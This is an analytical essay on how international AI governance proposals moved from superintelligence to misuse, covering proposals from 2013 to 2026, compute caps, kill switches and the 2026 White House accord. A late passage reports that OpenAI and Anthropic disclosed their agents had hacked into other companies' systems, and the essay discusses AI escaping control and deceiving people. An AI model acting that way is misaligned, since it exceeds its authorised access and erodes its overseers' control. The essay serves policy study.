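# From superintelligence to misuse: how the 2023 proposals for international AI governance changed the risk they addressed

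## The claimed shift, and what international proposals feared before 2023

International AI governance covers the treaties, standards and organisations through which states jointly manage artificial intelligence (AI), as well as many more proposals for arrangements that do not exist. Lawyers and researchers were drafting such proposals by 2013, and heads of government took up the subject in 2023. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, companies and academics had published competing plans for new international bodies, the UN Security Council had debated AI, and a group of states including the United States and China had signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England about the most capable AI systems.

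It is partly right to say that proposals for international AI governance shifted their focus from superintelligence to misuse in 2023. In this account, earlier writers on international control worried that a future machine, far more capable than people, might escape human control. The 2023 proposals, and the state texts that followed them, gave priority to the risk that people would deliberately use models already on sale, or close to it, to make a biological weapon, attack a computer network or spread disinformation. The account leaves out details needed to judge how far it is right, and whether new evidence, political usefulness or something else explains the change.

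### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence, also hypothetical, would be far more capable than people in practically every field. Hatz (2025) separates the two terms in much the same way in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Superintelligence risk, also called AGI-endpoint risk, is the harm that writers expect from either system as the end point of AI development.

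A general-purpose model, or foundation model, is trained on broad data and can do many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing code and answering questions about chemistry. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some authors, including Hatz, add that such models could have dangerous capabilities, which builds part of the conclusion into the definition. Dual-use means usable for both beneficial and harmful ends. CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

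Misuse is harm that a person or a state causes on purpose with an AI system. Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Both terms concern who or what causes the harm, whereas superintelligence risk concerns how advanced the system is, so the categories can overlap. If a state used an AGI to wreck a rival's economy, that would be both misuse and a superintelligence risk. A present-day software agent that deletes a company's files against instructions is a small loss of control. The phrase "from superintelligence to misuse" therefore combines two changes, one from future systems to present ones and the other from loss of control to misuse, and a document can make either change without the other.

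Claims about misuse also depend on a comparison. Uplift is how much better someone does a harmful task with a model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing tools, such as a search engine, already allow. In an invented example, researchers give 100 people a search engine and a difficult planning task, and 20 succeed. They give another 100 people of similar background the same task and a chatbot, and 26 succeed. A headline could truthfully report that 26 in 100 amateurs completed the task with a chatbot, but readers could not learn from it what the chatbot added, because most of the 26 would presumably have succeeded without it. The uplift is six more successes per 100 people, a 30 per cent increase over the baseline.

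The gap of six may itself be due to chance. If the chatbot made no difference and the true success rate was 23 per cent in both groups, a gap of six or more, in either direction, would still appear in roughly one such experiment in three. The uplift also depends on the comparison group. If that group had worked without internet access and only five of them had succeeded, the same 26 successes would have meant an uplift of 21, mostly from being able to look things up. Estimating marginal risk from uplift also requires knowing, for example, how many people want to do harm and whether the task in the experiment is the step that stops them. Help with planning a weapon adds little risk if would-be attackers then fail in the laboratory.

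### Proposals for control, 2013 to 2021

Five works from the decade before ChatGPT give the older concern its shape, and they are less uniform than the simple story suggests.

The oldest of these proposals, Wilson's 2013 paper *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, examines whether bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI could each cause a global catastrophe. Wilson concluded that bioengineering already could, through the accidental release or deliberate misuse of an engineered organism. His main example was a bird flu virus that scientists had modified in 2011. He considered AI a future risk, as the systems of his day, including IBM's quiz-playing Watson, were nowhere near the dangerous level. He feared an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines repeatedly improves itself. He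 thought this could lead to disaster in several ways, including a programming error that gives the system a destructive goal, a benevolent goal that conflicts with human interests, competition with people for scarce resources, and developers who ignore the principles of safe design.

Wilson wanted one binding treaty for all three technologies, with a standing body of experts. Once the experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, every state would have to regulate it or temporarily prohibit it, and its proponents could have to rebut the finding before continuing. Where nobody could estimate the probability of harm, the experts could still prescribe affordable precautions against the worst case, such as an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. Wilson applied the term "dual-use" to biological research, and he foresaw that the fields would merge,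 so that a sophisticated AI might use bioengineering to invent new technologies. But he listed engineered viruses and dangerous AI as separate risks, and his list of AI risks did not include a program that helps an amateur make a pathogen.

In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) argued that a state or company racing to build the first AGI has a motive to cut corners on safety if it expects an enormous advantage from being first. They preferred a joint project modelled on the International Space Station, in which all UN members would ratify a Benevolent AGI Treaty and a special UN agency would build the world's first and only AGI as a public good. For a world not ready to cooperate that closely, they proposed a watchdog with jurisdiction in every country and the legal power to freeze or terminate unlawful AGI programmes. They thought states were less likely to create the watchdog,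 because people agree more easily to build something together than to let an agency forbid them things.

Much of the harm their paper describes is nonetheless misuse. A belligerent state in control of an AGI could calculate how to destabilise a rival's economy, or spread code that disrupts power grids. An AGI could fabricate misinformation to suit whoever deploys it. They also asked readers to recall WannaCry, a ransomware attack that hit computers worldwide, and to imagine hackers releasing an AGI instead. Their paper on AGI thus already described two of the three harms that became prominent in 2023, cyberattack and disinformation. The difference was that the tool they had in mind in 2018 was an AGI, which they themselves considered speculative.

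Nindler (2019) went further on enforcement. His article examined the United Nations' capacity to manage existential risks (human extinction or something comparably permanent), with AI as the main case. According to *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Maas and Villalobos, he proposed an International Enforcement Agency to carry out a treaty on safe AI research and development. He modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes to check that states do not divert material to weapons, and on the commission that prepares for the nuclear test-ban treaty to take effect. The agency would draft safety protocols, and in extreme cases the Security Council could authorise force to support them. Its mission would also have ruled out help for any military purpose, so the plan addressed human intentions as well as dangerous research.

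In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) set aside contemporary machine learning and wrote about its successors, systems with intelligence at or above the human level. They started from the premise that making one such system safe does not make those in other laboratories safe. They sorted worldwide solutions by the number of advanced AIs that would exist: none, one that prevents all others, many that police one another, or AIs joined with people. They placed a UN control agency in the first group. *International AI Institutions* includes it among the proposals for new bodies, which overstates the case. Turchin and his co-authors wrote that, to work, the agency would need powers equivalent to those of a world government, with cyber weapons and possibly even nuclear ones, and they predicted "little or no support" for it. In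 an earlier draft, *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that discussing a solution did not mean advocating it.

In the published version, Turchin and colleagues looked for scarce inputs that a world authority could restrict, and picked out large data centres and chip factories, of which they counted around 200. A related idea later produced the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. They also thought that winning support for an agency would take a spectacular accident, for example a virus with machine-learning abilities that hacked hundreds of aircraft and crashed them into nuclear power plants. People worried about superintelligence thus already expected that it would take a nearer and cruder harm to persuade governments.

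Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, began with the near term and the problem that AI systems capable of causing harm will not stay inside one jurisdiction. He proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, again modelled on the IAEA. Its main red line was weaponisation. In the narrow sense, this covered lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, the focus of most diplomatic effort on AI until then. In the broad sense, it covered any system with a real risk of becoming uncontrollable or uncontainable. The agency would set safety standards, share information and give early notice of emergencies. It would also develop forensic methods for finding the people behind a "rogue" system, which presupposes a human culprit even though the scheme centres on loss of control.

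### Misuse and general governance before ChatGPT

Misuse also had its own literature. In February 2018, the same month as Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's paper, Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report focused on deliberate harm over about the next five years and grouped the threats into digital security (including automated hacking and phishing), physical security (including drone attacks) and political security (including surveillance and targeted disinformation). Biological weapons did not have their own category. The report's four main recommendations included that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and that researchers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, but none called for a new international agency.

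Researchers in the two literatures knew of each other's work. Turchin and colleagues listed the malicious use report among recent significant contributions to the problem they were studying, dangerous AI appearing somewhere in the world. *Governments need to take urgent action against global catastrophic risks*, written by researchers at the University of Cambridge in August 2019, listed malicious use alongside accident among plausible catastrophes. The U.S. government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also considered misuse by states. Its final report, in 2021, proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition whose tasks would include countering authoritarian regimes' malign use of new technologies.

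Other proposals did not start from a single danger. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) proposed an International AI Organisation that would serve as a forum for discussion and help to set standards. According to *International AI Institutions*, they wanted a neutral host country, little formality at first, and soft law, meaning guidance that does not bind states. Kemp and colleagues (2019) wrote for a UN panel on digital cooperation. Their submission, on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, opens with digital cooperation and the "use or misuse" of AI technologies, which they call dual-use. They asked for a coordinator of international AI law, an intergovernmental panel that would assess the field every three years, and a UN organisation that would build AI in the public interest. Given the centre's subject, the submission might have opened with extinction.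 The text alone does not show whether Kemp and colleagues fitted it to a UN audience or simply answered the panel's question, and the same problem arises with many documents of 2023.

These works support a narrower version of the claimed shift. People already worried about the misuse of AI before 2023, but they rarely used it to justify a strong international body. Authors who discussed inspectors, powers to halt research or the use of force mostly had AGI in mind, while authors who wrote about misuse, or about AI in general, mostly asked for forums, panels and better practice. Two exceptions are Wilson's treaty, which would have applied first to biology, and Chesterman's red line, which covered weapons. The pattern also rests on a handful of texts. *International AI Institutions* counts 49 proposals for new AI bodies, across seven types, and many of them date from 2023 itself.

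### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

The main events of the following year came close together.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable general-purpose model.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.
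- 22 May 2023: three leaders of OpenAI call for an international authority to oversee superintelligence.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- July 2023: two groups of researchers publish blueprints for regulating frontier AI, one domestic and one international, and on 18 July the UN Security Council holds its first debate on AI.
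- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1 and 2 November 2023: governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit.

The best-known statements of May 2023 concerned superintelligence and extinction. If misuse had become the main concern by July, new experiments are unlikely to have changed anyone's mind in the few weeks between. Evidence from earlier in the year could still have done so, if authors already had it but had not yet written it up.

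### Four questions and two explanations

Four questions apply to each document from here on:

1. Which harm comes first?
2. Do the authors ascribe it to existing models or to later ones?
3. What evidence do they cite?
4. Which institution do they derive from it?

*Beyond MAD?* warns of an arms race over a system that did not exist. It bases its argument on historical analogy and a game-theoretic model of racing teams, and it proposes a UN agency.

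The order of harms is a crude measure because an author may put either the most likely harm or the worst one first. The date matters because a warning about misuse can rest on a forecast, as the superintelligence papers did. One example is a warning that the next generation of models will help people make pathogens. Evidence can mean a comparison like the one in the invented example above, a demonstration without a comparison group, expert judgement, or assertion without support. The institution matters because a remedy can remain after the danger that first justified it has gone. Inspections of very large data centres suit a harm that only the largest models can cause, but they do little about a small model that someone has already downloaded.

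There are two rival explanations for the change, and they predict different things. The first is that people emphasized misuse because they had learned something about what models could do. The second is that they emphasized it because it was convenient, since ministers already had laws, treaties and staff for weapons and hacking, and could act on misuse without taking a view on superintelligence.

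| | If evidence drove the change | If convenience drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Misuse moves up after tests or incidents reveal what models add | Misuse moves up when a summit, hearing or bill needs a subject |
| Citations | Authors cite experiments with a comparison group and keep to what those found | Authors cite demonstrations, authorities and one another, or nothing |
| Reaction to null results (tests that find no clear uplift) | Authors soften the claim or move misuse down the list | Authors keep the claim and transfer it to the next model |
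| Choice of audience | The same people give everyone the same order of harms | Officials hear about misuse, while colleagues hear about superintelligence |

None of these tests is conclusive. A null result from a small trial is weak evidence that a model adds nothing, just as the gap of six in 100 was weak evidence that it adds something, so an honest author may reasonably keep a claim despite it. Someone who warned about future models from the start has nothing to retract when a present one performs poorly, so reactions to null results are most informative for authors who blamed existing models. Speakers also have legitimate reasons to choose topics that suit their listeners, as a diplomat does when talking about weapons at the Security Council. And a person can hold a belief on good evidence and also notice that audiences respond well to it.

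The release of ChatGPT is another possible explanation. Few members of the public had worked with a general-purpose model before November 2022, when ChatGPT let anyone with a browser try one. Wider access meant more people could try to misuse a model, which could have made misuse a higher priority before anyone had run a trial to measure uplift. In the table, this explanation would resemble the evidence explanation on timing and the convenience explanation on citations.

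## OpenAI's 2023 call for a superintelligence agency, and others with the same aim

Three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an international inspection agency in May 2023, about ten weeks after the company released GPT-4. Their short blog post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), proposed the agency for future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", not for GPT-4. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They argued that because such systems might pose an existential risk, the world could not simply react to harm after it happened. They named nuclear energy and synthetic biology as earlier technologies of that kind. They did not mention biology again, or the possibility that a chatbot might help someone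 make a pathogen.

### The three proposals

OpenAI first proposed that the leading developers coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, much as Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy had suggested in 2018. Alternatively, developers could agree to limit how fast the capability of the best systems grows each year, and a new organisation could back the agreement. Such a limit requires a measure of capability that rival developers accept, and OpenAI's post does not include one.

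The second proposal was "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence efforts. Any project above a threshold would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and restrict how widely they deploy a system and how they secure it. OpenAI left open whether the threshold should measure capability or resources such as compute. Inspectors can usually test a model's capability only after a developer has trained at least part of it, but they can count the chips and electricity for a large training run before it starts. OpenAI hoped that tracking compute and energy would make the scheme workable, but gave no figure for the threshold. It imagined that companies would first adopt parts of the future rules voluntarily, individual countries would then impose them, and the international agency would follow. The agency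 was to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

Third, they proposed technical research on how to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open question. The agency depends on this research because inspectors can test for compliance with a safety standard only if somebody knows what a safe superintelligence would look like.

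The post presents no experiment and does not explain how the catastrophe would happen. Its wording could refer to loss of control or to a state using a superintelligence against its enemies. The post hardly mentions misuse, although its acknowledgements include a specialist in the subject, Miles Brundage, first author of the 2018 report on malicious use.

Altman and his co-authors also rejected a halt to building superintelligence. They wrote that the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders is rising, so stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Their own agency would face part of the same problem, because it would have to find every project above its threshold.

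They said that companies and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and modify, should be able to work below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They judged the risks of existing systems "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and thought society's likely ways of handling those risks seemed appropriate. They warned that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would water down the focus on superintelligence. They cited no test of what GPT-4 offered beyond a search engine, so their reassurance about existing models is no better supported than their warning about future ones.

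### One sentence on extinction

Eight days later, Altman and Sutskever signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The 22-word statement ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but does not explain how AI could cause extinction, cite evidence or propose an institution. According to its preface, the statement was meant to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show experts and public figures how many others took those risks seriously.

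The list of signatories therefore had to serve as evidence. It included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Expert judgement is some evidence, and people who run laboratories know things that outsiders do not. But they also have products to sell, and the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

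People could sign the sentence whether they feared an engineered pathogen or an AI system escaping human control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributed the risk more specifically to "advanced, future AI systems". In it, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use and misinformation among the "immediate" risks and extinction among the risks from later systems. He wanted governments to address both, and he said that reducing the risk of extinction would require global action.

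### One laboratory for the world

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, a small group of authors published much more detailed plans. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI and a moratorium everywhere else. They argued that inspection after training would come too late, because a system might improve rapidly while it trains, and that states do not need to build a biological weapon before they can regulate it.

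Under the treaty, each member state would order the cloud companies on its territory to refuse any training run above a compute limit. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. A group of 1,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would reach it in about a month. According to the proposal, cloud companies already track the size of training runs, so domestic enforcement would need no new monitoring. Later, the members would keep a directory of advanced chips and deny chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

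The laboratory's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable systems that they could prove safe. Only after succeeding would they move slowly to stronger systems, stopping whenever the proof failed. The building would have no Internet connection, and staff who leaked secrets could go to prison. All member states would share in the results, beginning with narrow scientific tools, such as those for medicine.

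Hausenloy and colleagues supported the plan with research papers on AI risk, Senate testimony that the inner workings of current models are largely impossible to understand, and calls for global governance from politicians and executives, including OpenAI's post. They acknowledged that better algorithms could make compute a poor guide to a model's power, in which case the limit would have to fall, and that they lacked "substantial empirical evidence" for the safer designs on which the laboratory's work would rest. They did not discuss whether states would agree to any of it. In partial answer to OpenAI's claim that a halt would require global surveillance, they quoted the compute researcher Lennart Heim, who estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. Monitoring 30 organisations would be intrusive, but on a much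 smaller scale than global surveillance.

Like OpenAI, they left weaker models outside their scheme, but for a different reason. They wrote that they did not wish to dismiss the misuse of such models, but that these models act under human supervision and people can largely control them. That argument works for loss of control but does little against misuse, where the person supervising the model is the one who intends the harm.

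Miotti developed the plan further with Akash Wasil in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), written for the governments about to meet at Bletchley Park. The paper added a lower "danger threshold" and a "kill switch" to the laboratory and the cap. Between the danger threshold and the cap, a company could develop a system only after giving regulators positive evidence that it was safe. Possible criteria included showing that the system could not deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking its safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. Miotti and Wasil conceded that experts did not yet know how to provide such evidence. The kill switch was a standing arrangement through which a government could quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model from use.

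Their evidence was of several kinds:

- **Expert statements.** They cited the extinction statement, Hinton's departure from Google and an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe.
- **Forecasts.** Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028. Amodei expected systems that would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years.
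- **Test results.** GPT-4 had scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam for American lawyers.
- **Polls.** Among Americans, 83 per cent believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

None of this measures the risk of extinction. Exam scores measure some of a model's abilities but not whether it would resist its owners, and polls record what people fear. The authors said that the systems of 2023 were not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks. But they believed that the risks could arrive very soon, and that governments could not wait for proof because a catastrophe might be the first clear proof.

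For a practical example, Miotti and Wasil turned from superintelligence to the misuse of an existing chatbot. To test the kill switch, they suggested a drill in which officials imagine that a new way of prompting ChatGPT lets its users commit highly dangerous cyberattacks, and OpenAI takes the service offline for a few minutes.

In November, the draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and the danger threshold at 10²¹. The 1,000 chips above would reach the danger threshold in about 42 minutes. States would also prohibit AGI and superintelligence, however little compute they needed, and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. The preamble describes the danger as coming from uncontrolled systems "or from human misuse" and gives neither priority.

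### A partial change

Some international proposals continued to focus on superintelligence in 2023, and they added numerical limits and a draft treaty months after other authors had begun to put misuse first. As before, people worried about AGI proposed the most coercive institutions, but they now also mentioned pathogens and cyberattacks, either as a nearer danger or as an example that officials would understand. Miotti wrote or co-wrote all three autumn texts, however, so they are closer to one campaign than to three independent judgements.

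These texts also complicate one test of whether evidence or convenience drove the change. They cite authorities and one another, which the test treats as a sign of convenience. But nobody can run experiments on a machine that does not exist, and asking governments to ban the industry's largest projects was hardly convenient. When misuse proposals rely on similar citations, they should be compared with what could have been tested, since existing models were available for experiments.

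### The exemption: protection or delay

OpenAI's exemption for existing models has a reasonable defence. Licences and audits have fixed costs that a large company can easily absorb but a small firm or volunteer project may not be able to. An agency with few inspectors would probably do better to watch a handful of very large training runs than thousands of small ones. The exemption applied only to the regulation proposed in OpenAI's post, so ordinary law would still have applied to GPT-4.

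One objection to the proposal is that its exemption covered OpenAI's own best product. The agency would come only "eventually", after a voluntary stage, and because OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold, no government could tell when the duties would begin. Miotti and Wasil objected to companies' voluntary safety policies because under them a system counts as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous. The same objection applies to a threshold set above every existing model. For anyone who worries mainly about misuse, a further problem is that a model may help an attacker long before it outperforms experts in most fields.

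The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also have spared most developers, but Miotti and Wasil put that figure at around the size of ChatGPT, so it would have applied to the largest laboratories immediately. The interests of small developers therefore justify a threshold, but not one above the best model on the market. OpenAI's case for that higher threshold depended on its other claim, that existing models carried only ordinary risks, and it gave no evidence for this. The post does not show whether OpenAI wanted to delay regulation, but its threshold would have delayed regulation by the agency.

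### From a proposed ban to an official term

The campaign against superintelligence reached a much wider public two years later. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute published a statement on 22 October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The institute's own release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signatories ranging from Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, to Steve Bannon. It lists no serving head of a leading AI laboratory, whereas three had signed in 2023.

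The institute again cited a poll, in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. Bengio mentioned both misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and malicious use in his comment. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed in both years, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. This demand is close to the burden of proof that Miotti and Wasil had wanted.

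Treaty drafts became stricter as well. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement's first article forbids states to develop superintelligence or seek to, and obliges them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent its development in countries outside the agreement. The researchers argued that the agreement had to be stronger than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of a weapon that already exists, because it had to prevent superintelligence from being developed even once, anywhere.

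MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, published in May, gives its main purpose as reducing the risk of human extinction and describes fifteen articles, including training limits measured in FLOP. In the conference version of the paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) wrote that the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but that the political will did not yet exist. Miotti was still arguing for a treaty in June 2026, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

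Governments began using the word "superintelligence" that September but did not adopt the proposal. On 25 September, after a summit between presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

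The accord commits companies to four layers of oversight, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with controls for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure the models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees the process. The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that it does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

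Apart from its title, the accord has little to do with superintelligence as Altman or Miotti used the word. It applies to the frontier models that companies are training and selling now, and the threats it lists are mostly those of misuse. The exception is the clause on unintended access, which brought loss of control back into an official text, but as a risk of present systems rather than of a hypothetical superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, citing Reuters, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had by then disclosed that their own AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

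Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI. In 2023 he and his co-authors had suggested that companies might begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what an international agency would one day require. The accord's audits resemble that first stage. The accord also allows that governments might later turn its steps into law, which was the second stage of the 2023 proposal. It does not provide for the third stage, an international authority with the power to inspect.

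The official meaning of the word is looser still. On the day of the accord, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He explained at the signing that "super is the best word of all". For now the two terms have the same legal meaning, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, and the order places no duties on private parties. In American government documents after September 2026, the term can therefore refer to any AI system, and its frequency is no measure of how much officials fear a machine beyond human control. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a separate legal definition, which only Congress could enact. In late November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, would soon make the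 term mandatory. The Commission had published no proposed rule by then, according to *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?* in the Tamil newspaper Maalaimalar.

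## Two research blueprints of summer 2023 and the evidence they cited

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders asked for an agency to oversee superintelligence, which nobody had built. By the end of August, two groups of researchers had published plans for international institutions to govern general-purpose models, and neither group gave superintelligence as the reason. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, described four possible bodies. Its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, and included Yoshua Bengio, who had just signed the statement on extinction, and Miles Brundage, first author of the 2018 report on malicious use. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), published in August, described a single body in detail.

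Both groups wrote about frontier AI, a term that Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had defined in July in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), mainly for use in domestic law. Lewis Ho and Robert Trager co-wrote all three papers, so the papers are not independent judgements.

### Four bodies for advanced AI

Ho and colleagues started from eight tasks that might require international action, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips. They grouped the tasks under four institutions, each with a precedent.

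| Body | Task | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Bring experts closer to agreement on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to assess, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), IAEA | Standard-setting is slow, and states may not join |
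| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give underserved countries access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Wider access may spread dual-use technology |
| AI Safety Project | Gather researchers, chips and models for safety research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Companies may refuse access, and their own safety teams may lose staff |

They called these idealised models, left open whether new or existing organisations should fill the roles, and did not claim their grouping was the best. They discussed early work at a seminar in September 2022, so the project began before ChatGPT's release. It is unclear from their acknowledgements which harms that early work emphasised.

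"International Institutions for Advanced AI" begins its case for international action with the benefits of AI. Poorer countries might lack the computing power and training to use advanced AI, and companies might not build it for their needs. The paper proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative largely to address these problems. It then turns to the risks, starting with misuse.

The Governance Organization is the closest of the four to OpenAI's proposed agency, and Ho and colleagues cited OpenAI's post as one proposal of this type. They described several degrees of monitoring. At the mildest, countries would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter organisation would check whether each country had adopted the recommended rules, and the strictest would find and inspect large data centres. They expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree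 on.

Misuse also puts the bodies' aims in conflict. The Collaborative could use its models to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure or to detect disinformation campaigns. But Ho and colleagues thought models good enough for this work might themselves pose an exceptional risk of misuse. They suggested excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only those that accept common rules.

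### What they said AI could do "today"

Ho and colleagues described the dangers mainly in one paragraph of a passage on shared risks. They wrote that "AI systems today are already capable" of inventing or reinventing dangerous chemicals and of solving foundational problems in synthetic biology, and that malicious actors could turn such abilities into weapons. AI might also help people build cyberweapons, by searching code for weaknesses or producing polymorphic malware, which keeps changing its form. They added that existing systems already caused problems of misinformation and disinformation, and that more advanced ones were leading malicious actors to explore new methods. Finally, they expected accidents to matter more as people gave AI systems more important jobs.

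The paragraph mixes present and possible harms. Disinformation is described as a harm that has already begun, and cyberweapons as a possibility. In chemistry and biology, the ability exists "today" but the weapon is only a possibility. A minister's adviser reading quickly could easily miss this distinction and conclude that existing AI was already helping people make biological weapons.

Ho and colleagues expected the danger to be most widespread later, as training became cheaper. They estimated that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. Once many more people could afford to train a dangerous model, governments might have to consider controlling chips and other inputs. Ho and colleagues warned that such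 controls would also obstruct beneficial uses.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, not companies or their models. The scheme has four steps:

1. The IAIO and national regulators agree minimum standards for how a country must regulate AI companies and data centres.
2. The IAIO assesses whether a country has put those standards into law and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
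3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them.
4. In a stronger version, a country receives certification only if its own law contains these trade restrictions.

Suppose a company in country A sells translation software built on a model from country B, and country B is not certified. Country C, which is certified, refuses the software even if A is certified too. The company has a reason to find another model, and B has a reason to adopt the standards.

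The fourth step addresses a common weakness of international agreements, which is that each state would rather leave the burden of punishing violators to others. Under this step, a state that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk losing its own certificate, and with it access to other members' markets. Trager and colleagues conceded that this version would need more political will at the start. They also warned that the departure of a few large markets could weaken or end the agreement.

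Similar arrangements already exist in aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. ICAO, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee aviation, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues reported that worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved over those 75 years, so the figures do not show how much of the decline ICAO caused.

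The IAIO proposal suggested, as one possible set of standards, that each country license models trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that use more than a certain amount of compute for training, and data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. A company that wanted to train a model above the FLOP threshold would submit its plans, arrange a risk assessment and apply for a licence. The proposal that October for a single world laboratory instead made 10²⁴ FLOP a cap.

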